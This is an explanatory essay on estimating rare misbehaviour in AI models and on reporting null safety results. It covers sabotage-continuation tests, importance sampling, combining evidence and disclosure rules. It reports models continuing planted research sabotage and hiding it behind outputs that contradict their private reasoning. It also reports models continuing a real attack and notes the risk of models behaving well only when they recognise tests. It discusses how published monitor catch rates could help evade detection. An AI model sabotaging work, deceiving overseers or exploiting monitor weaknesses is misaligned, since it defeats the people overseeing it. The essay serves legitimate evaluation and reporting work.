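Suppose a model misbehaves only in a situation that arises in one session in 100,000, and does so in 7% of those sessions. On average, it then misbehaves in 7 of every 10 million sessions. A developer sampling ordinary sessions would need more than four million of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the developer starts every trial in that situation, 42 trials are enough for the same chance.

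The 7% comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers four Claude models working as research agents inside an AI company. In the unprompted test, each model carried out whole tasks alone, with opportunities to sabotage the research. The suite's 297 scenarios vary in the purpose and method of the research and in whether the research threatens the model's continued operation.

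UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any of the four models. Its automated judge flagged some transcripts, but staff reviewed them and attributed the flags to errors by the judge. Souly and colleagues had also found no sabotage in an earlier round with four other models. If each of the 297 scenarios counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on each model's rate of sabotage is about 1%.

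For the continuation test, UK AISI had a separate model generate transcripts in which an agent reasons about sabotage and begins it. The testers cut these off at various points and gave them to the model under test as its own history. They checked whether the model disclosed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
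| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

The unprompted test did not distinguish between these models, but the continuation test suggests that they differ. It also showed that when the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's visible output disagreed with its private reasoning in 65% of cases, for instance by presenting the work as harmless. The figure was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why. Its summary also omits the number of runs, so readers cannot put an upper bound on Opus 4.7's true rate, given its observed zero, or judge whether 3% and 4% reflect a real difference.

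The overall rate of sabotage is hard to estimate from the 7% continuation rate. If several models share work inside a company, one may inherit a transcript that another has already corrupted. The company could try to estimate how often that happens and multiply it by roughly 7%. For sabotage that Mythos Preview starts by itself, the unprompted test gives only an upper bound of about 1% on how often it starts. Multiplying that 1% by 7% does not give a valid bound, because a model may be more likely to continue sabotage it chose to begin than sabotage it finds in its history. UK AISI acknowledges that the link between continuing and initiating sabotage is unclear.

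The starting point can also be a real incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) reports how often several models continued an attack that arose during the institute's own testing. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 continued the attack even in circumstances where, when asked, they stated that the maintainer (the person who looks after a software project) was real.

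Anthropic's simulations of its own break-ins had produced no run in which a model did severe harm while stating that both the systems and the people were real. The results are compatible, because Anthropic examined what its models stated during a run, and a model may hold a view that it states only when asked. But it would have been wrong to conclude from Anthropic's null result that these models stop once they recognise a real person.

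UK AISI wants to search for realistic scenarios that make models fail, because a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it is confident of success. Such a search would probably find more cases, but it would also make it harder to estimate how often models fail in actual use, since nobody would know how often those scenarios occur there.

### Extrapolating from the tail

A single response either shows the behaviour or does not, so 1,000 harmless responses don't show how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful one. One prompt may have a one-in-10,000 chance and another a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred prompts and use the highest values to forecast the maximum among many thousands.

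They first convert each probability p into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, gives three possible shapes for the top end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape. The share of prompts that score above ψ, written S(ψ), then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale when ψ is high:

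ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting back gives the elicitation probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Under this formula, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities (p) above one in a million and the top 0.1% above one in 10,000. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold step in rarity, it reaches 6.1 for the top 0.01% of prompts and 4.1 for the top 0.001%, where p is about 1.7%. So among 100,000 similar prompts, the developer should expect one that produces the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test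 prompts would almost certainly have shown no cases.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each. The researchers used as few as 100 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across the main set of tests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ones.

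Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. In a more realistic check, they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key ingredient or term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce such a response more than half the time.

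The fit uses only ten prompts, so an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate. It also needs measurable probabilities. If 500 responses to every prompt contain no case, there are no scores to fit, and the developer has only an ordinary null result. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, and always to prompts from the same source as the test. Attackers who adapt to the model would break the assumption that later prompts come from that source.

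The method should also fail when the worst cases have a different cause from the rest. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might commit sabotage only when it encounters some trigger. The scores of prompts without the trigger would lie on a smooth line, but that line would not predict what the model does when the trigger appears.

### Estimating the probability directly

Statisticians have another method for rare events, importance sampling, which uses a second process that produces the event more often and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of outcome x under the original process and q(x) its probability under the altered one, the estimate from k samples is

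(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the samples that show the behaviour

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 times, and an altered version does so 20% of the time. Of 500 responses from the altered version, about 100 are harmful. Each harmful response is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered version, which averages 0.0005. Adding these weights and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the original model's rate. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful responses about 95% of the time.

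Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in small models with one to four layers. They asked how often a random input makes the model choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running about four billion inputs. They then tested methods for estimating these probabilities, allowing each method about 65,000 runs of the model.

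One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that trigger the token. Another used the model's activations, its internal values just before it chooses a token. The best of these activation methods split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into four billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the activation methods and then ordinary sampling.

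Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that use activations because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone can easily estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that this weakness mattered in practice. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero, which is another null result. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent.

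Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare token in steps. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, generates variations on them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that pass each threshold, so five steps with a 10% pass rate each give one in 100,000. The estimates were less biased than the older activation method's but more scattered, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations was wrong. The older method scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily, so a developer making a safety claim might reasonably prefer it.

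In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later applied importance sampling to whole responses from five openly available, safety-trained chat models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely response to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 varied responses to each.

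Angell and colleagues estimated such rates using unsafe versions of each model, which they made by adding a vector to the model's activations that shifts it away from refusing. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. If a 20-fold saving held for the behaviours that developers worry about most, a budget of 100,000 samples would lower the feasibility boundary from 14 in a million to about 0.7 in a million.

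However, an accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests without trying to defeat the safety training, and the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance with one of the rewordings. Estimates for many wordings are more useful. The researchers could use 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to reliably forecast the risk from the worst of the rest.

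The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. So far, Angell and colleagues have tried it only on single responses from models that do not reason at length before answering. The method is also sensitive to false positives. Ordinary responses each have a weight of around 1 in the estimate, so if the judge wrongly flags one of them among 500, it adds 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the true rate in the example above.

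Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's weights instead. They train it towards the event while penalising it for departing too far from the original model's behaviour. Unlike Angell's method, theirs needs no initial examples of the event. They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most easily verified setting, the method averaged over 800 times the efficiency of ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. These results partly answer Kaur's challenge, because the efficiency gain grows as the event gets rarer. However, the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were far simpler than sabotage.

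Yang and colleagues also point out that the weights they observe cannot show that the altered model covers every route to the event. Suppose a model can reach a harmful outcome in two ways, one with probability one in a million and the other with probability ten in a million. Training makes the first happen half the time and leaves the second unchanged. In 1,000 samples, about 500 would be cases of the first kind, and the estimate would be one in a million with a small apparent error, although the true rate is 11 times higher. There is only about a 1% chance that the samples would include a case of the second kind, and a single such case would raise the estimate to about one in 1,000. A developer who reports such an estimate therefore has to explain why the search would have found other routes, much as it would have to justify a claim about a detector's sensitivity.

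### Combining a null result with other evidence

Below the feasibility boundary, a developer can also set a clean test beside other evidence, such as monitoring, an examination of the model's internal activity or a review of its training. If the sources are independent for a safe model and for an unsafe one, their likelihood ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

If two searches would each catch an unsafe model 80% of the time, and neither produces false positives, a search that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. If both find nothing, the combined ratio is 0.04, and a reader who began with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe ends at about 4%. Five such searches would lower it to 0.03%.

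The multiplication fails if the same thing can defeat several sources at once. Suppose there is a 15% chance that an unsafe model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well in all of the searches. Otherwise, each catches it 94% of the time, independently of the rest. Each search still has an overall catch rate of 80%, so tests of the searches one at a time would reveal no difference. The chance that both of two searches miss is now

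0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06² ≈ 0.15

instead of 0.04. The table shows what happens to a reader who starts at 50%.

| Clean searches | Probability of an unsafe model if misses are independent | Probability with a 15% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 13% |

More searches of this kind can never lower the ratio below 0.15, the probability of the shared failure. Kaur's limit on tests that all depend on one decision by the model therefore also applies to combined sources.

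A weaker source of evidence can add more than a stronger one if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the developer has two clean searches and adds monitoring that would catch the unsafe model only 50% of the time, but whose misses don't depend on whether the model recognises tests. If the monitoring finds nothing, the combined ratio halves to about 0.08, and the reader's probability that the model is unsafe falls from 13% to 7%. A third search with an 80% catch rate would have left it at 13%. Two clean benchmarks therefore add less than they seem to if the same judge scored both, and an interview with the model adds little to a test the model could have recognised.

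Butler and Finelli met the same problem in aircraft software. Engineers hoped to reach extreme reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But separate teams can make the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli argued that showing the failures to be independent at such low rates would take as much testing as showing the whole system's reliability directly.

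AI developers face a milder form of this problem when they combine evidence. To claim a combined ratio of 0.01, a developer must show that all its sources together would miss fewer than 1% of unsafe models. By the rule of three, showing this directly requires about 300 independent models known to be unsafe, each caught by at least one source.

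## What a report should disclose and how to word it

The calculations so far need inputs that usually only the developer has, so its report has to supply them.

### Nine disclosures

1. The target behaviour and the rule for counting a case, including how the developer treated attempts and borderline cases. Without them, a reader cannot infer that milder forms of the behaviour were absent too.
2. What the developer counted as one trial. Without this, a reader cannot infer how many separate chances the behaviour had to appear.
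3. The exact number of cases and of trials, in the same unit, including earlier runs of the same test. Without the two numbers, a reader cannot infer a rate. Without the earlier runs, a reader cannot tell a clean result from the best of several attempts.
4. How alike the trials from one source are, or at least how many sources there were. Without this, a reader cannot use the bound for independent trials. For 1,000 clean trials that bound is 0.3%, but if they came from 20 templates and each template always gives the same outcome, it is 14%.
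5. The measured sensitivity of the whole search, with the number of positive controls planted, the number caught and who wrote them. Without it, a reader cannot get from "none flagged" to "few occurred".
6. The upper bound, with its confidence level and method. A statistician could calculate it from the other items, but most readers will otherwise take zero cases to mean a rate of zero.
7. The model version, with its safeguards and any fallback models. Without it, a reader cannot infer anything about the released model from the tested one.
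8. The conditions searched, such as the tasks, session lengths, tools, settings and users, and any kinds of use that the developer knows it left out. Without them, a reader cannot extend the result to actual use.
9. Who reviewed the flags, how many they dismissed and how many they could not decide. Without this, a reader cannot infer from "no confirmed case" that the reviewers saw nothing suspicious.

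### How existing proposals compare

The closest existing proposal is Kaur's reporting template for red-team null results. A developer would fill in its 22 fields once for each category of harm and each model. Kaur asks for the exact counts in one unit, an exact bound on those counts and a second bound that allows for correlation. The developer must also report how often its procedure succeeds against a positive control and against an acceptably safe model, and the resulting likelihood ratio. In the last field, the developer states whether it suspects the behaviour is too rare to find by sampling. If so, it must declare that null results cannot certify this category at any feasible scale, and name the other evidence it relies on.

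The template has no field for the scoring rule, although Kaur argues that changing the rule changes the rate. It also lacks fields for the model snapshot, the safeguards and the people who reviewed the flags. For the correlation between trials, the developer can give either an estimate from the run itself or an upper bound. After a null result, the correlation can't be estimated from the run because every trial had the same outcome, so the developer has to give an upper bound and would probably need data from a different test to justify one below 1.

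*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader standard, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Reviewers give a system card one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The information has to be in the card itself, so a reference to another paper does not count. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a high score shows only that the reporting is good, because a thorough report can describe a badly flawed test.

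STREAM covers most of what Kaur's template lacks. Under STREAM, a report should state which version the developer tested, whether it is identical to the released one, which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to get around them. The report should also give the graders' qualifications and explain how they settled disagreements.

Under another STREAM criterion, a report should state which scores would be strong evidence that a capability is absent, and whether the developer chose them before the test. In one of its invented examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would rule out expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. Choosing a detection limit before a search serves the same purpose.

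However, McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for scores rather than for counts of rare events, and three of its criteria work less well when there are no cases:

- Its minimum for uncertainty is a measure such as a confidence interval or a standard error. With no cases, a developer could report "0%, standard error 0%" and appear to comply.
- It asks how well an automated grader agrees with human graders. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the grader catches two, with no false alarms. It agrees with the humans on 99.2% of responses, but its sensitivity is 20%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that STREAM suggests and that corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.33. That is a useful warning, but nobody can put it into a formula for an upper bound.
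- It lets developers leave out disputed items if they say so. In one of its examples, graders exclude 7% of responses because they cannot agree. In a search for a rare behaviour, the disputed responses are the ones most likely to be cases. If a developer excluded 70 of 1,000 and found no cases in the other 930, it could report a bound of 0.3% when up to 7% of all responses were cases.

The table compares the two proposals with the nine disclosures.

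| Disclosure | Kaur's template | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and counting rule | Category and threat model, but no scoring rule | Threat model, scoring method, origin of the rubric, a sample item |
| Trial | Yes | Number of items and runs, but not which are independent |
| Exact counts | Yes | Number of items, with a summary such as the mean |
| Correlation | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity | Success rate of the procedure on a positive control | Agreement between graders |
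| Upper bound | Two, one of them adjusted for correlation | Any suitable measure of uncertainty |
| Model version | No | Yes, with safeguards |
| Conditions searched | Similarity to actual use, reworded prompts, held-out attacks | Prompts, tools, resource limits, alternative conditions |
| Reviewers | No | Yes |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has produced two relevant documents. The first, AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the three stages of AI 800-2 as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

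The second document, AI 800-3, is about statistics. According to NIST's *New Report*, common ways of reporting benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance or misjudge the uncertainty. Kaur and McCaslin's group make much the same complaint. NIST tested a remedy, generalised linear mixed models, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. These statistical models separate the sources of variation in the results, such as item difficulty. A null result has no variation to separate, so an evaluator would have to add a prior or data from another test.

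Both NIST documents are about benchmarks, so a developer would have to adapt them for monitoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is also limited to automated evaluations.

### A preliminary audit of nine documents

In the nine developer documents that Kaur reviewed, only one reported outcome had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. This was presumably the Claude 2 result of four prompts out of 328. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

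This finding needs some caution because Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, and leaves the full audit to separate work. The paper also does not give the number of endpoints in the nine documents, so readers cannot calculate what share of the endpoints fell short.

The documents are also fairly old. They cover GPT-4, GPT-4o, several generations of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and the latest dates from May 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives both numbers for some prompt-injection tests, such as 2 successes in 2,800 attempts. So the finding may be out of date for test results, but it still applies to that card's monitoring claims, which come without totals.

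### Matching the wording to the evidence

Kaur suggests that developers state the claim their evidence supports instead of the raw observation. If a laboratory runs AdvBench's 520 prompts to test for a harm whose rate is about 0.01% and sees no harmful output, it should report an upper bound of one in 174. "No harmful outputs were observed" is also true, but readers can't tell from it how easily the test could have missed the harm.

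The table arranges possible wordings from weakest to strongest. Its numbers are invented and describe a search of 10,000 independent sessions.

| Wording | What the developer must have |
|---|---|
| "Our monitors flagged no case of X." | A definition of X and a description of the material |
| "Our monitors flagged 140 sessions, and reviewers confirmed no case of X." | The number of flags and an account of the review |
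| "At 95% confidence, the sessions we searched contain fewer than five cases of X." | A measured sensitivity, here 50% |
| "At 95% confidence, our search would confirm X in fewer than 0.03% of sessions of this kind." | A count of independent trials |
| "At 95% confidence, X occurs in fewer than 0.06% of sessions of this kind, given a sensitivity of 50%." | Both the sensitivity and the count |
| "At 95% confidence, X occurs in fewer than 1.3% of customers' sessions, if our search covered 99% of the situations they meet and none is over five times as common in their work." | Both, and a defensible linking assumption |

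No search can support the statement "The model does not do X." If the developer thinks X is too rare to sample, it could write, "A search of this size would probably have missed X at the rate that concerns us, so our claim rests on other evidence", and then describe that evidence.

According to Anthropic's September sentence, its monitoring "did not find any instances" of behaviours including sandbagging, overtly malicious actions and long-horizon strategic deception. The rewritten version below shows how much a full statement would add. The numbers in bold, the sampling method, the planted sessions and the reviewers are all invented, because the card does not describe a search like this one.

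> We searched for sandbagging, overtly malicious actions and long-horizon strategic deception, using published definitions that count attempts as well as completed acts. We took one session at random from each of 10,000 projects in which our staff used the released version of Claude Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards. Our monitors flagged 140 of these sessions. Three employees who had not helped to train the model read them all, reached a decision on each and confirmed no cases. Without telling the reviewers, we had also planted 100 sessions for each behaviour, written by a separate team. The monitors and reviewers together caught 90 of the malicious ones, 60 of the sandbagging ones and 20 of the deceptive ones. If real cases are as easy to catch as planted ones, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.045% of sessions of this kind contain a case of overtly malicious actions, fewer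 than 0.075% a case of sandbagging and fewer than 0.3% a case of long-horizon strategic deception. Only 2% of the sessions lasted longer than eight hours. We make no claim about use by customers.

The bounds use the same method as the earlier ones for planted cases. Taking one session from each project avoids counting related sessions as separate trials, so the developer does not have to estimate how correlated those sessions are.

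The original sentence treats the three behaviours alike, but in the rewritten version readers can see that the evidence about deception is the weakest. The upper bound for deception is more than six times the bound for malicious actions, although the monitors searched the same sessions for both.

A summary needs a shorter statement, such as "Monitoring of 10,000 internal sessions found no confirmed cases of sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or strategic deception, but it missed most planted cases of deception." A developer that has not planted any cases could write, "Our monitors found no confirmed cases, but we have not measured how many they would miss." This wording supports only a weak conclusion, but it is honest and needs no new experiment.

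### Objections to disclosing more

Publishing catch rates could help people avoid detection. Someone who reads that the monitors caught 90% of malicious sessions but only 20% of deceptive ones learns which kind of misconduct is less likely to be caught. A future model might learn the same thing if the card is in its training data. This is a serious reason to keep some details private, especially the planted transcripts and the features that set off the monitors.

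Most of the nine disclosures, such as the number of trials or the identity of the reviewers, would not help anyone get past a monitor. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the card. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

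A developer can also publish less detail about sensitivity without saying anything false. In the rewritten example, it could give a single bound of 0.3% for all three behaviours and omit the separate catch rates. A reader could still work out that the monitors catch one of the behaviours poorly, but not which one.

Exact-looking bounds may also make readers too confident. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in the sampling and in the controls. If real sandbagging is harder to catch than planted sandbagging, the 0.075% bound could be far too low. Newspapers and politicians may repeat the number without its conditions. A developer that wrote only "we found none" would at least not have supplied a misleading figure.

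But "none" also suggests a figure, zero. It is better to show how much the bound depends on its assumptions. For instance, the developer could add that the sandbagging bound would rise to about 0.4% if the search caught only 10% of real cases. The developer should also state the main condition in the same sentence as the number. If the developer cannot defend an assumption, it should choose a weaker wording from the table that does not need that assumption.

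Controls also take time, and developers have little of it before a release. McCaslin and colleagues observe that companies write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with many teams under pressure. Writing convincing examples of deception over a long session might take weeks, and the developer may need new ones for the next model.

Kaur's answer that the template needs only data laboratories already hold is true of the counts but overstated for sensitivity. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaur writes that developers must estimate a procedure's success rates rather than assume them, and that the rate against safe models is the harder one to estimate.

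It is better to start with the few null results on which the release decision depends. Even 20 controls give a usable bound, as in the earlier example. The rest of the list takes little effort. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote model answers for STREAM, they found that many of its criteria needed only a few sentences.

Some readers will object that system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages, are already long enough. Nine more entries for every behaviour might bury the important warnings, and caveats that nobody reads do more to protect the company than to inform the public.

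This is a good argument against adding more prose, but a table with one row for each null result would fit twenty results on a page or two, and it could replace some of the existing text. The developer could state shared details, such as the model version and the reviewers, just once, as STREAM already allows for several of its criteria. In the summary, where space is tightest, one clause about the search's main weakness is more useful than a list of every limitation.

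### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

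The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* deals with uncertainty in several places but has no clause on null results or upper bounds. Signatories commit to evaluations with "internal validity", meaning results that are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. The glossary lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power as examples of ways to demonstrate this, but does not require them. The chapter sets no minimum sample size.

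When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin that accounts for possible weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Their risk estimates do not have to be numerical, and the chapter gives "probability: unlikely" as an example.

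For each relevant evaluation, the company must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. Five samples help an official see what the test was like, but they are little use for checking a claim that a behaviour is rare. If 10% of the outputs showed the behaviour, five random samples would contain no case 59% of the time.

Much of the detail behind a null result could reach the AI Office without appearing in a public system card, because companies have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Evaluation teams that say they have no time for controls get some support from the chapter, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

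Among US states, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent audits. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirements start a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

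Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an annual audit in which the auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the Act and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. Checking legal compliance is different from checking whether the developer's tests could have detected a behaviour. Kaur wants independent evaluators to do the latter by judging whether a test has enough statistical power and coverage to support the developer's claim.

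Illinois also requires each new or substantially changed model to come with a report that includes a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Wilson Sonsini adds that large developers must provide these summaries in a machine-readable format, which would suit a table of null results. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. If developers began routinely publishing sensitivities and upper bounds, the law would arguably encourage those disclosures too.
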